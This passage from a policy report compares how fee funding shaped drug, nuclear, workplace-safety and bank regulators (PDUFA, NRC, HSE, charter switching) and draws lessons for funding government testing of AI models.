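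Olson's study covers far more events than GAO's, but its counts are less reliable because doctors report only some of the reactions they see, and they may report more when a drug is new or in the news. The FDA also gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious illnesses, whose patients are more likely to end up in hospital anyway. Olson's statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. Her finding also concerns the speed of reviews, which could have had similar effects if taxpayers had paid for all the extra reviewers.

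Faster approval also helps patients who need the drug. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under PDUFA was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, or the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

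On these figures, the programme did much more good than harm. But the 140,000 extra years of life were converted from a dollar gain at an implied $100,000 per year, not counted among patients. Part of that gain is extra profit for drug companies. The estimate of harm is deliberately high for the withdrawn drugs, because it attributes all the damage they did to the Act, but it leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on sale.

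Philipson and colleagues also credit PDUFA with the shorter review times, so their estimate includes the effect of the extra staff. If Congress could have hired the same people with tax money, patients might have gained most of these years of life without any fees. The study is good evidence that quicker reviews were worth having, but not that industry had to pay for them.

The gain also depends on patients being unable to get a drug until the regulator approves it. AI developers can release a model without a test report, so faster government testing wouldn't give the public the same benefit. It could still be useful if officials or the developer needed the findings before release.

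### Fees, deadlines or staff?

PDUFA changed how much money the FDA had for reviews, where that money came from, and how much pressure reviewers faced to finish on time. Comparing the years before and after 1992 cannot separate the effects of these changes from each other or from those of other changes in the 1990s, such as better computers or political pressure to approve AIDS drugs more quickly.

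Researchers at the University of Michigan and Harvard tried to separate the effect of staff numbers from the effect of how the staff were funded. Their study in *Health Affairs* found that the fee programme itself had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). The researchers argued that more staff meant faster reviews, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. They also rejected the claim that the system gave special treatment to larger, more powerful companies.

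*How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, a Cato Institute article, is more doubtful about the effect of money, saying there was little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget affected review speed before the fees began. It offers two other possible explanations for faster reviews: fees gave officials new reasons to hurry, or politicians used their control over the money to make the FDA work faster. If either is right, giving the FDA more tax money in 1992 instead might have achieved less.

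I think the extra staff explain most of the improvement, because it is hard to see how the FDA could have cut waiting times so much without another thousand people. But the bunching of approvals must have a lot to do with deadlines, because more staff alone would give the FDA no reason to finish so many reviews in the weeks before a particular date.

Carpenter and his colleagues similarly argued, according to Psychiatric Times, that the FDA could be just as efficient, with less risk of unexpected safety problems, if it relied more on staff and less on deadlines. Companies might be less willing to pay on those terms. They accepted the fees because they expected faster decisions, and a law that offered only a larger FDA would have made faster decisions less certain.

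The evidence on regulatory capture is weaker than the evidence on deadlines. The safety studies don't show that the FDA favoured companies because they paid it, and the *Health Affairs* study found no sign that it favoured large companies. Industry's influence over the review targets is easier to see because it negotiates them openly. Companies can get faster reviews this way even if reviewers judge every drug honestly.

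### Agencies that depend more on fees

Several foreign regulators depend more on fees than the FDA does. Demasi reports that industry provides 96% of the funding for Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) and 86% for the British medicines regulator, the MHRA.

The TGA also has more money at stake in its deadlines than the FDA does. It generally has 255 working days to evaluate a new medicine, and it loses a quarter of the evaluation fee if it takes longer. For the FDA, a missed deadline can hurt its reputation and its position in the next negotiation. On paper, the TGA therefore has a stronger reason to rush.

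Comparing withdrawals in the two countries would not isolate the effect of fees. Australia is a small market, and companies often apply there after they have applied in the United States or Europe. The TGA may then know how a drug has performed abroad, and it can use other regulators' assessments. If Australia had fewer withdrawals, the FDA's work might be part of the reason.

Approval rates are also hard to compare. Companies may withdraw a weak application before one regulator can refuse it, but wait for a formal refusal from another. Countries also differ in what they count as a new drug, how long patients have been using it, and how carefully doctors report side effects.

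Britain's experience shows that an agency can get a high share of its budget from fees and still not be well funded. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, used to earn money by assessing medicines for the European Medicines Agency, but lost this work when Britain left the European Union. Later delays in its reviews could reflect the lost income, departing staff or new duties, and the share of its budget that comes from fees can't be used to tell these causes apart. Isolating the effect of fees would require a regulator that changed who paid it but kept the same staff, deadlines and powers, and no medicines agency is known to have done that.

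## Nuclear power and workplace safety: charging by the hour

A drug company pays the FDA the same application fee however long the review takes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants, bills companies by the hour for much of its staff's time. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, also bills by the hour, but in most workplaces it inspects, it charges only if an inspector finds that the firm has broken the law. Either method could change where inspectors go, how long they stay and whether firms want to talk to them.

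### How the NRC divides its costs

The NRC charges by the hour for work on a particular company, such as reviewing its licence application or inspecting its plant. Annual fees on licence holders cover the rest of its costs to be recovered. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the total to recover at $818.8 million. Hourly and similar charges should bring in $188.2 million of this, or 23%, and annual fees the other $630.6 million.

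Congress has changed the share of the NRC's budget that the industry pays several times. A 1990 budget law required the NRC to recover roughly its whole budget through fees. Companies objected to paying for work that didn't benefit them, and Congress lowered the share in steps to 90% by 2005. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to recover about 100% again, after subtracting the cost of a list of excluded activities. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 added to that list.

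In 2026 the excluded work costs $152.6 million of a $971.5 million budget, so taxpayers pay about 16% even though the law sounds like it requires full cost recovery. For example, they pay $14.4 million for general security work and $13.7 million so that universities and other non-profit educational institutions are exempt from fees. Another $19.2 million prepares the NRC to regulate advanced reactors. Congress could divide the costs of AI testing similarly, with taxpayers funding new methods for testing agents and developers paying for the tests themselves.

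### One reactor's bill

The standard rate for 2026 is $337 an hour. To get this figure, the NRC divides $788.9 million of staff and overhead costs by the 2.34 million hours that its staff expect to spend directly on regulatory work. Less than half of the $788.9 million is pay for the people who do that work.

The rate rose from $318 in 2025 even though the costs behind it fell by about 3%. The NRC expected to have 121 fewer people doing direct work, mostly because of resignations under a government scheme to shrink the workforce. Fewer working hours therefore had to cover central overheads that had hardly changed. If a government cut the staff of an AI evaluator that billed by the hour, developers could likewise pay more for each hour of testing.

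The table shows the bill for a hypothetical reactor that uses 5,000 hours of the NRC's time in a year. Any work by outside contractors would cost extra.

| Charge | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly charges | 5,000 × $337 | $1,685,000 |
| Annual fee for an operating reactor | $527.6m ÷ 95 reactors | $5,554,000 |
| Annual fee for spent fuel and decommissioning | fixed | $325,000 |
| Total | | $7,564,000 |

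If the work took 20% longer, the company would pay another $337,000, which is only 4% of its total bill. The annual fees are much larger but easier to predict, because every reactor pays the same amount. Even so, the NRC did not publish the final figures until June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year they cover.

The annual fee also depends on how many reactors are open. If one of the 95 closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, each of the others would pay about $59,000 more, an increase of 1%. Ten closures would add about $650,000, or 12%, to each remaining reactor's fee. In practice the increases would be smaller, because the NRC would save some money by inspecting fewer plants. The return of the Palisades plant to the list in 2026 held the fee down slightly. An AI levy would rise much more when a company left, because so few companies would pay it.

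### New designs and slow reviews

A company that wants approval for a new reactor design but has no operating reactor doesn't pay the annual reactor fee. It pays mostly hourly charges, so a review that takes 20% more hours costs roughly 20% more. The company also has no electricity to sell during the review.

Congress responded by ordering a lower rate for advanced reactor applicants, and the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) put that rate into the regulations. In 2026 these applicants pay $154 an hour for eligible work, a rate that is lower because it leaves out overheads. A review of 20,000 hours would cost $3.1 million at this rate, compared with $6.7 million at the standard one. Taxpayers cover the difference, which should come to $19.4 million across all applicants in 2026, so the discount doesn't raise anyone else's fees.

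Even at the lower rate, a review can take more hours than the applicant planned for. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with caps on its hourly charges. The caps took effect in August 2026, and the NRC plans a separate rule on the deadlines. The NRC (2026) said in a letter to Congress that the caps would make costs more predictable and promote efficiency.

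A cap protects an applicant from an open-ended bill, but the companies that operate reactors would probably pay for the hours above it, since their annual fees cover whatever the NRC doesn't collect by the hour. A cap may also put the same kind of pressure on the NRC's reviewers that deadlines put on the FDA's, because the agency couldn't bill the applicant for the cost of any extra hours.

Even without a cap, billing by the hour gives the NRC little reason to work slowly, because Congress decides how much the agency can spend. If its reviewers bill another 1,000 hours, the NRC collects $337,000 more in hourly charges and needs $337,000 less from annual fees, so it has no more money than before. An AI evaluator that could keep and spend its hourly income would have a much stronger reason to prolong its tests.

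The NRC's recent figures contain no sign that it has been prolonging its work. It expected to charge reactor companies and applicants $15.5 million less in hourly fees in 2026 than in 2025, partly because it had found quicker ways to review applications to extend reactors' licences and had finished a large review of a small reactor designed by NuScale. The annual fee for each operating reactor rose by 4%, partly to make up for this drop. But Congress and the White House were pressing for faster reviews, and the NRC might have behaved differently without that pressure.

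### Hourly charges at chemical plants

HSE has billed by the hour since April 1999 at plants covered by Britain's major accident hazard rules, known as COMAH. These are plants, such as chemical works, where an explosion or a leak of poisonous gas could kill many people. After two years, the consultants Deloitte & Touche evaluated the charges. They sent questionnaires to 314 companies and received 109 replies.

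Some companies suspected that inspectors who had to choose between two jobs would do the one they could charge for. Some inspectors said that they had targets for chargeable days and felt under pressure to meet them. In its response to the evaluation, HSE said that its policy was not to set targets for chargeable hours, but that it did set targets for COMAH work and these had "budgetary implications". Local managers may have turned the COMAH targets into targets for chargeable time. People in the chemical industry also complained that inspectors had stopped attending a regional safety group's meetings because they couldn't charge for the time, though the inspectors later returned.

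This is the best evidence from either regulator that charging can affect where inspectors spend their time. The multitask model predicts this effect, since managers can count chargeable days much more easily than the value of a conversation at a safety meeting. But HSE said it had no evidence that inspectors had ignored serious hazards to do chargeable work, and the evaluation found no effect on HSE's broad strategy.

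According to CMS Law-Now's *Environment law update* (2002), HSE also concluded that charging had not harmed safety in the industries covered. Major accidents are rare, so two or three years is too short to show much about them.

Companies found it hard to budget for the charges. HSE replied that it couldn't forecast its hours because they depended on what its inspectors found. Every large plant had to submit a report on how it would prevent accidents, and more of these reports than expected had failed HSE's assessment. An AI evaluator would have the same difficulty, since it might need several more weeks if a model behaved strangely in the first test. HSE had considered replacing the hourly charges with a levy, but it lacked the legal power to impose one.

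Charging led companies and inspectors to prepare better for visits and hold more focused meetings. But the evaluation found no overall change in efficiency, and about a quarter of the companies that replied thought HSE had become less efficient. Some blamed the time inspectors spent recording their hours.

Accounts of HSE's hourly rates conflict. CMS Law-Now reported that they were significantly lower than rates elsewhere, but HSE's response mentions a promise to reduce rates that the consultants' work suggested were high. HSE's version is probably right, because HSE had no obvious reason to invent a criticism of itself.

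### Charging only firms that break the law

Fee for Intervention, which began in October 2012, covers most other workplaces that HSE inspects. HSE's *What is fee for intervention?* explains that a firm pays only if an inspector finds a material breach. This means a breach of safety law serious enough for the inspector to notify the firm in writing. The law makes the fee depend on the inspector's opinion that a breach has occurred.

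The rate has been £188 an hour since April 2026, according to HSE (2026). When it announced the increase, HSE said it had set the rate to recover its full costs. The firm pays for the visit in which the inspector found the breach, and for related work such as writing letters and checking that the firm has fixed the problem. If the visit takes two hours and the other work takes four, the bill is 6 × £188 = £1,128. If the inspector finds nothing serious, or gives only spoken advice, the firm pays nothing.

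The government had told HSE in 2010 to save at least 35% over four years, and HSE expected the fee to replace some of the lost funding. Ministers had considered charging every firm that HSE inspected, but thought it unfair to charge firms that obeyed the law.

The fee raised much less than the government expected. The forecast was £31 million in the first year and £37 million in the second, or about £43 million over the first 16 months, including a small amount from separate charges for drilling boreholes. Between October 2012 and January 2014, HSE invoiced £10,680,443, according to Construction Management, which is about a quarter of the forecast. Invoices came to more than £15 million in 2023/24, according to HASpod (2025), a safety-services company that cites HSE's annual report. That is still far below the £39 million a year the government expected in the long run, even before adjusting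 for inflation.

The shortfall in revenue isn't enough to show that the fee left enforcement unchanged. HSE would probably have come closer to the forecast if it had set out to raise as much money as possible. But its income would also have fallen if inspectors who disliked the fee avoided charging it by giving spoken advice instead of a written notice.

#### The two reviews of 2014

Martin Temple, who led an independent review of HSE for the government, said in his *Triennial Review Report* (January 2014) that the fee could harm the public's view of HSE's integrity, according to Out-Law's *Health and safety watchdog's 'fee for intervention' scheme has been effective*. He recommended ending the link between the fee and HSE's funding. If that was impossible, and HSE couldn't show that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm, he said the government should phase the fee out. Temple accepted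 that this would significantly affect HSE's finances, according to Mondaq.

Five months later a second review recommended keeping the fee. Alan Harding, a professor of public policy at Liverpool University, chaired the review panel, which had members from a trade union, the Federation of Small Businesses and a government department. The panel found no evidence that the fee had influenced HSE's enforcement policy, and "no compelling evidence" that HSE was using it as a "cash cow", according to The Construction Index.

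The panel's conclusion is more credible because the trade union and the small-business federation would have had good reasons to object if the fee was distorting inspections. However, the panel only analysed data and earlier research that HSE had supplied, and the fee had been running for less than two years.

A distortion would also be hard to recognize in such data. The Construction Index reports that about one visit in three led to an invoice. HSE could increase its income by visiting more firms that were likely to be breaking the law, but a good inspector would choose the same firms for safety reasons. The choices would differ mainly for workplaces where breaches are rare but could kill many people, and the most dangerous of those already paid under the COMAH rules.

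The panel was better at showing how the income could affect the rules. Some critics wanted HSE to charge only when it served a formal enforcement notice, a more serious step than a letter. The panel rejected this partly because it would have "a direct, negative effect on HSE income", according to LRB Consulting's *Fee for Intervention*. HSE's need for money was already being used to argue which firms should pay, even though the panel also urged HSE not to set revenue targets or let the fee influence how many inspectors it had or which firms they inspected.

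A regulator that relies on income from a fee for faults will lose money if the fee persuades firms to obey the law. During a trial before the fee began, some firms said that the prospect of paying would make them more careful, and the panel later found some evidence that the fee encouraged better safety management.

An AI evaluator that charged only when it found a dangerous capability would have a reason to choose tests that nearly always find one. It could earn money quickly by testing weak safeguards, since a red team may need only hours to get past them. It would earn nothing for finding that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, although that finding might take months to establish and would be very useful to officials.

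### Disputes over invoices

At first, a firm that disputed its bill had to argue its case mainly before HSE, which had issued the bill. The firm could raise a query and then take the dispute to a panel of two HSE managers and one independent person, whom HSE appointed. Kennedys' *FFI scheme* explains that HSE could charge the firm for the panel's time if the firm lost, but did not compensate the firm if it won.

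OCS Group UK asked the High Court to review this process. The company dropped its case shortly before the hearing in 2017 after reaching an agreement with HSE, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017). HSE then consulted on a new process. HSE now sends every dispute to a panel independent of HSE, according to Designing Buildings' *Fee for intervention FFI*. The planned changes would also give firms the right to see HSE's evidence and make submissions to the panel.

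The inspector's line manager at HSE reviewed the query in the first stage. A firm that loses before the independent panel has to pay for the dispute. Out-Law reported that HSE expected to charge about £129 an hour, plus a lawyer's fee and travel costs for the other panel members. HASpod puts the average invoice at about £700, so five or six hours of the panel's time could cost as much as the original bill.

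Because of these costs, a firm may well pay a bill it thinks is wrong, so a small number of disputes wouldn't show that the bills were fair. In a later report on how appeals had worked in practice, the law firm Ashfords still asked whether the process needed further changes to give firms confidence in a fair and independent hearing.

A large AI developer could easily afford such a dispute. It might challenge the finding as well as the price, because a report that its model is dangerous could do it far more damage than the bill. Under Fee for Intervention, the fee depends on the finding, and a firm that shows there was no material breach owes nothing. A fee that is due whatever the test finds would at least separate arguments over money from those over the result.

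### Firms that stop asking for advice

The evidence that charges discourage firms from asking for advice is somewhat better than the evidence that regulators drag out reviews or look for faults to raise money, but most of the evidence about advice is still based on what people said rather than what they did.

At the COMAH sites, HSE gave advice free of charge, but the evaluation found that companies and inspectors weren't sure it was free. HSE thought companies might also be avoiding it because a request for advice could lead an inspector to take action against them, which HSE would charge for. Fee for Intervention creates the same problem. A firm can ask for help without paying, but if it invites an inspector to look at one machine, the inspector may notice a serious fault in another, and HSE would charge for dealing with that.

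Local councils enforce the same safety laws in places such as shops and offices. When the government proposed the fee, most of them didn't want to join the scheme, partly because it would conflict with their role in helping firms. Many people who commented to Temple's review said the fee was harming relations between firms and inspectors, according to Prior's *Report blasts loathed Fee for Intervention scheme*.

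Harding's panel was less worried and found that firms and inspectors generally continued to work together, but it may have missed some unhappy firms. The consultancy WorkNest relayed a claim that some critics had stayed silent because they didn't want to seem opposed to regulation. Firms that avoid inspectors are also likely to avoid such a panel.

The fee could also discourage firms from reporting injuries, because a report can lead to an inspection. Ragnar Löfstedt, who reviewed safety law for the government, warned of this before the fee began. In interviews during the trial, firms said that others might stop reporting, but none said it would do so itself. This is weak evidence that the fee discourages reporting, though few firms would admit to planning something illegal.

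Fees that discourage contact would do more harm in AI testing than in workplace safety, because developers don't have to let CAISI or AISI test their models. An HSE inspector can visit a factory that never asks for advice, but an evaluator that lost a developer's cooperation would have to wait for the model's public release and test that version.

The NRC's lower rate suggests a partial remedy. Companies can discuss a design with the NRC before filing an application for less than half the standard price. An AI evaluator could make such early discussions free. It would also have to promise not to charge for anything it learned from them, since free advice at the COMAH sites didn't reassure companies that feared being billed for follow-up work.

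## Banking: when the firm can choose its regulator

An American bank can often switch regulators, unlike a British factory that dislikes the Health and Safety Executive's charges. The bank's supervisor depends on its charter, the licence it needs to operate, so a bank that changes its charter pays its fees to a different agency. Banking is therefore a useful test of how a regulator behaves when being strict could drive away a firm that pays it fees.

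Until 2011, a bank had four main options:

| Charter | Main supervisors | Who charged the bank for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | OCC |
| Federal thrift, a savings bank that mostly makes home loans | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | OTS |
| State bank inside the Federal Reserve System | State regulator and the Federal Reserve | State regulator only |
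| State bank outside the Federal Reserve System | State regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State regulator only |

The OCC and OTS were both part of the Treasury, but they relied on fees from the banks they chartered, as the Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* pointed out. Larger banks paid more, so losing one big bank could hurt an agency's budget. The center, which campaigns for borrowers, argued that both agencies had come to see banks as customers and avoided actions that might make a bank leave.

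Even the largest banks have changed charters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that Chase Manhattan switched to a state charter in 1995 and that its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004. State agencies advertise to attract banks, often by promising easy access to officials. Small banks also tend to prefer state charters because the fees are lower. A bank may therefore switch to save money or time, as well as to escape a strict examiner.

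### Countrywide's move in 2007

Countrywide Financial was one of the largest American mortgage lenders. In March 2007 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) approved its plan to turn its national bank into a federal thrift, which would change the bank's regulator. The bank would keep its existing offices and main lines of business, according to the agency's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007).

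The plan moved $88.9 billion of assets to the new charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* called this a win for the OTS and a loss for the OCC, which had supervised the bank, and for the Federal Reserve, which had supervised its parent company.

Countrywide said it would be better placed to grow with a single primary regulator, National Mortgage News reported. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, linked the move in its report to the OCC's closer scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of "option ARMs". These mortgages let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so their debt grew.

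Countrywide may also have had financial motives. HousingWire relayed a report that OTS required less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under its old regulators, Countrywide would also have had to record a loss immediately when it eased the terms of a loan. These explanations are compatible with Countrywide's own, since a company with only one regulator has less paperwork and no second regulator to object to its loans.

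The new charter didn't save Countrywide, which Bank of America bought in 2008. Countrywide had made many of its bad loans before it switched in March 2007, so the switch probably didn't ruin it. The case is good evidence that a firm may change regulators to avoid scrutiny, but weaker evidence that OTS treated Countrywide gently to keep its fees.

### What official inquiries found

Washington Mutual's failure in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The thrift held more than $188 billion in federally insured deposits, and OTS was its primary regulator. A Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, used OTS as its case study of regulatory failure. Agarwal and colleagues report that the Senate investigation blamed the collapse largely on delayed action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by OTS and the FDIC.

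A delay doesn't by itself show that OTS was protecting its income. Its officials may have expected house prices to recover, or feared that public action would frighten depositors. The FDIC had only backup authority over federally chartered banks, and its board had limited even that, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012). An inquiry into one failed bank can document what officials did and wrote to each other, but not how they would have acted if taxpayers had paid them.

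The same difficulty arises with the OCC and Citigroup. In November 2008 the FDIC's board met to consider rescuing the bank. According to minutes that CSBS quotes, Citigroup was rated 3 for liquidity (its ability to pay what it owed on time) on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, asked how this could be when the OCC was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks. The Comptroller, John Dugan, replied that the 3 essentially anticipated the rating after the rescue. Bair answered that the FDIC didn't rate other banks that way. The OCC would have lost fees if Citigroup had closed, but it also had the much larger worry of a financial panic.

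### The same banks under two examiners

A simple comparison of strict and lenient regulators is misleading when banks choose their own regulator, because risky banks may choose the lenient one. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying state banks where state and federal examiners took turns, as a 1994 law allowed. These banks were examined every 12 months, or every 18 months if they were smaller. A bank couldn't choose which examiner came next, so if its ratings rose and fell with the examiner, the examiner was the likely cause.

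The study covers banks from 1996 to 2010 that started with one of the two best ratings. The overall rating, known as CAMELS, summarises a bank's capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk.

Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of the more serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions. The largest gap was in the management rating, which probably leaves the most room for judgment.

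Who examined a bank also affected its accounts. In federal periods, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so banks seem to have expected a tougher examination. Lending didn't grow more slowly in federal periods.

State leniency seems to have led to more troubled banks. A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had been much harsher on it than state examiners. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gap, roughly the difference between a typical gap and an unusually large one, raised the likelihood by 40%. But the researchers caution that the best number of troubled banks isn't zero, so the result doesn't prove that federal examiners got the balance right.

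State regulators charge for supervision, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. State and federal examiners also differ in their training and their ties to the local economy, so fees may not be why the states were more lenient. The table shows how much the gap in leniency widened with a one-standard-deviation change in each factor.

| Change of one standard deviation | Increase in state leniency relative to federal examiners |
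|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer examiners later hired by the financial industry | About 25% |
| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less spending on training | About 10% |

Unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs and lending. The researchers treat later jobs in finance as a sign of skilled examiners, so the third row is evidence against the theory that examiners are lenient because they hope banks will hire them. More experienced examiners were also less lenient. The number of examiners per bank and the agency's budget relative to the assets it supervised made no clear difference.

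The result for large banks is the study's closest measure of the effect of fees. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the exact fees, so they used a bank's size as a stand-in. But a large bank also employs more people, is harder to understand, and can more easily bear the cost of changing its charter. The researchers accept that they can't tell these explanations apart. Some states may also pay the fees into a general fund, so the regulator doesn't directly keep them.

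The rotation therefore isolates the effect of having a state examiner, but not the effects of funding or of competition between regulators. The study does include some evidence on competition: more banks opened in, or moved to, states whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Banks may have chosen those states for their leniency, or a booming local economy may have attracted banks and made examiners optimistic.

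### Objections from state regulators

An early draft by Agarwal and colleagues, from January 2012, said regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states. CSBS, which represents the state regulators, replied in March that the researchers had no evidence of capture and had misunderstood how examinations work. State and federal examiners share information, often attend each other's meetings with a bank, and agree on the rating when they examine it jointly. They can also change a rating between examinations, as they frequently did during the financial crisis.

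The first objection, that examiners coordinate, doesn't explain the gap very well, because coordination should make their ratings more alike. The true difference in attitude may therefore be larger than the measured one. The researchers also got the same results in the 2013 version when they left out the larger banks, which examiners usually visit jointly. Changes between visits are a more serious problem, because the study could attribute a downgrade to the wrong agency.

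CSBS also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct. State examiners may know a local market better, and can sometimes solve a bank's problems without a downgrade. Banks with large gaps between their state and federal ratings later ran into trouble, which is evidence against the milder ratings, but local knowledge could still justify some of them.

State regulators also questioned who had done the research. Two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, as American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported, and no one had consulted the states before the draft appeared. The concern is reasonable because the study finds federal examiners to be better, but it doesn't identify an error in the study.

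By 2013 Agarwal and colleagues had dropped the claim about capture. They reported no support for what they called the "corruption" hypothesis, because neither a state's record of corruption nor its examiners' later careers in finance explained the leniency. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their study in 2014. Their results count against the idea that examiners were doing favours, but managers' worries about the budget could still explain leniency in a state without corruption.

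### Using the fee schedule

*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) uses features of the fee schedule to estimate how fees affect supervision. This can work because banks of similar size can bring in different amounts of extra revenue when they grow. Suppose a bank pays $100 a year for each $1 million of assets up to $1 billion, and $50 for each $1 million above that. Its supervisor gains $1,000 a year if a bank with $990 million in assets grows by $10 million, but only $500 if a bank with $1 billion grows by the same amount.

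The two banks should otherwise be much alike, with similar numbers of employees and about the same complexity, so local jobs or confusing accounts would not easily explain a sudden difference in how supervisors treat them. Fees would be the most likely explanation. The rotation study can't isolate the effect of fees in this way, because state and federal examiners differ in many ways at once.

A fee schedule has weaknesses as a test. Other rules may use the same size threshold, and a bank may adjust its size to lower its fees. Any estimate applies mainly to banks near a threshold, not to a very large bank that supplies much of an agency's income. And because American banks can change charters, comparing them can't show how a fee would affect a regulator whose firms couldn't leave. Kisin and Manela's study was still a working paper when *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* cited its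 2017 version, and the argument that follows doesn't depend on Kisin and Manela's results.

### When the payer can leave

The money a regulator risks by being strict depends on how likely the firm is to leave as well as on the size of the fee:

expected yearly loss = (increase in the chance that the firm leaves) × (its yearly fee − the yearly cost of supervising it)

Suppose a firm pays its regulator $10 million a year and costs $4 million to supervise. If a harsh report would raise the chance of the firm leaving from 5% to 25%, the regulator's expected loss from issuing it is 0.20 × $6 million, or $1.2 million a year. If the firm can't leave, the loss is zero however large the fee. Fee dependence is therefore most dangerous when the payer can leave, especially when it pays much more than it costs to supervise.

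The end of OTS gives some support to this reasoning. Congress abolished OTS after the crisis, and the OCC absorbed it in 2011. Granja and Leuz found in *The death of a regulator* that supervision of the former OTS banks then became stricter. The OCC was also funded by fees, so fees alone can't explain why OTS had been more lenient. Thrifts now had one fewer regulator to choose from and new officials in charge, and either change could explain the stricter supervision.

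Banks could still switch regulators after the merger, and many small ones moved from federal to state charters, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Those that stayed under stricter supervision kept lending. Granja and Leuz found that former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, with most of the increase at banks that had plenty of capital.

### What this implies for AI testing

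AI developers have more freedom than Countrywide did, because a bank must have some supervisor and a developer can refuse government testing altogether. Lehman Brothers is a closer parallel because, before it failed in 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw it through a voluntary programme and the Federal Reserve didn't supervise it. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) uses Lehman as an example of a firm that faced no binding penalty for heavy debt or a shortage of ready cash, but doesn't claim that this alone caused the failure.

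Evaluators such as CAISI and AISI already risk losing access to a model if they offend its developer. A fee could add a financial loss, depending on how the law imposed it:

| Arrangement | Does the evaluator lose money if a developer declines a test? | Does it lose early access to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests, paid for by taxes | No | Yes |
| Voluntary tests, with a charge for each test | Yes | Yes |
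| Voluntary tests, with a compulsory levy | No | Yes |
| Compulsory tests, with a compulsory levy | No | No |

Charging for each voluntary test is the worst of these arrangements, because a developer can withdraw both its money and its model by declining the test. A compulsory levy protects the evaluator's income, but the developer can still refuse access to its model.

Developers could also favour one country's evaluator, much as banks favour one charter. If AISI charged for tests and CAISI didn't, a small company might go only to CAISI. Even without fees, a developer might prefer the evaluator that keeps its findings private. No developer is known to have switched for either reason. If the US government asked companies to finish American tests first, they could also end up favouring CAISI without choosing to.

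Unlike in banking, a developer can give the same model to both evaluators. Each then has a reason to be thorough, because the other may find what it missed. Governments could save money by taking turns instead, but evidence from banking suggests that this could weaken testing. When state and federal examiners stopped examining banks together and began to alternate, the banks got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to weaker supervision rather than healthier banks.

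A compulsory levy works best in a market that developers would lose too much by leaving. A large developer could escape New York's levy only if it stopped operating in the state or fell below the law's thresholds. Meta and TikTok went to court over their European fees but kept operating in Europe. A small country has less power because a company could lose little by delaying its launch there. Even in a large market, a company can escape the levy by giving up frontier models, as Alder did in the earlier example.

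Firms that can't switch regulators can still lobby the one they have. Research published by the Cato Institute estimated that lobbying reduced a bank's probability of a severe enforcement action by 44.7%. The effect held for every regulator studied but was stronger for national banks that lobbied the OCC. The banks that lobbied also took more risk, so safety alone doesn't explain their milder treatment.

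A levy also can't remove a government's interest in its own economy. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and a national evaluator might similarly hesitate to damage a company that employs many people in its own country. The results on training and experience suggest that levy money could help if the evaluator spent it on training and keeping skilled testers.

An evaluator with a guaranteed income might also become complacent. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical study of private regulators for AI companies, considers paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if the government discovers that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour. In the model, this rewards good regulators even when every company behaves safely, whereas a bounty for each unsafe company caught would then pay them nothing. The method would be harder to use on a government's own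 evaluator, because taking back the money would leave less for the next tests. The government would also have to learn of the missed danger some other way, perhaps only after an accident.

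## Separating the company that pays from the choice of tester

A bank that switches charters leaves its old supervisor and stops paying it at the same time. Evidence from banking therefore can't show whether supervisors become lenient because banks fund them or because banks can switch to another supervisor. If the funding causes the leniency, governments should pay for AI testing out of taxes. If the ability to switch causes it, developers could safely pay, as long as someone else chose their testers.

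The earlier formula for a regulator's expected loss suggests that the problem lies in letting firms choose their regulator, since a firm that can't leave can't punish its regulator by leaving. That argument is only theoretical. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed how auditors got work and were paid, then checked their readings against independent measurements.

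### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

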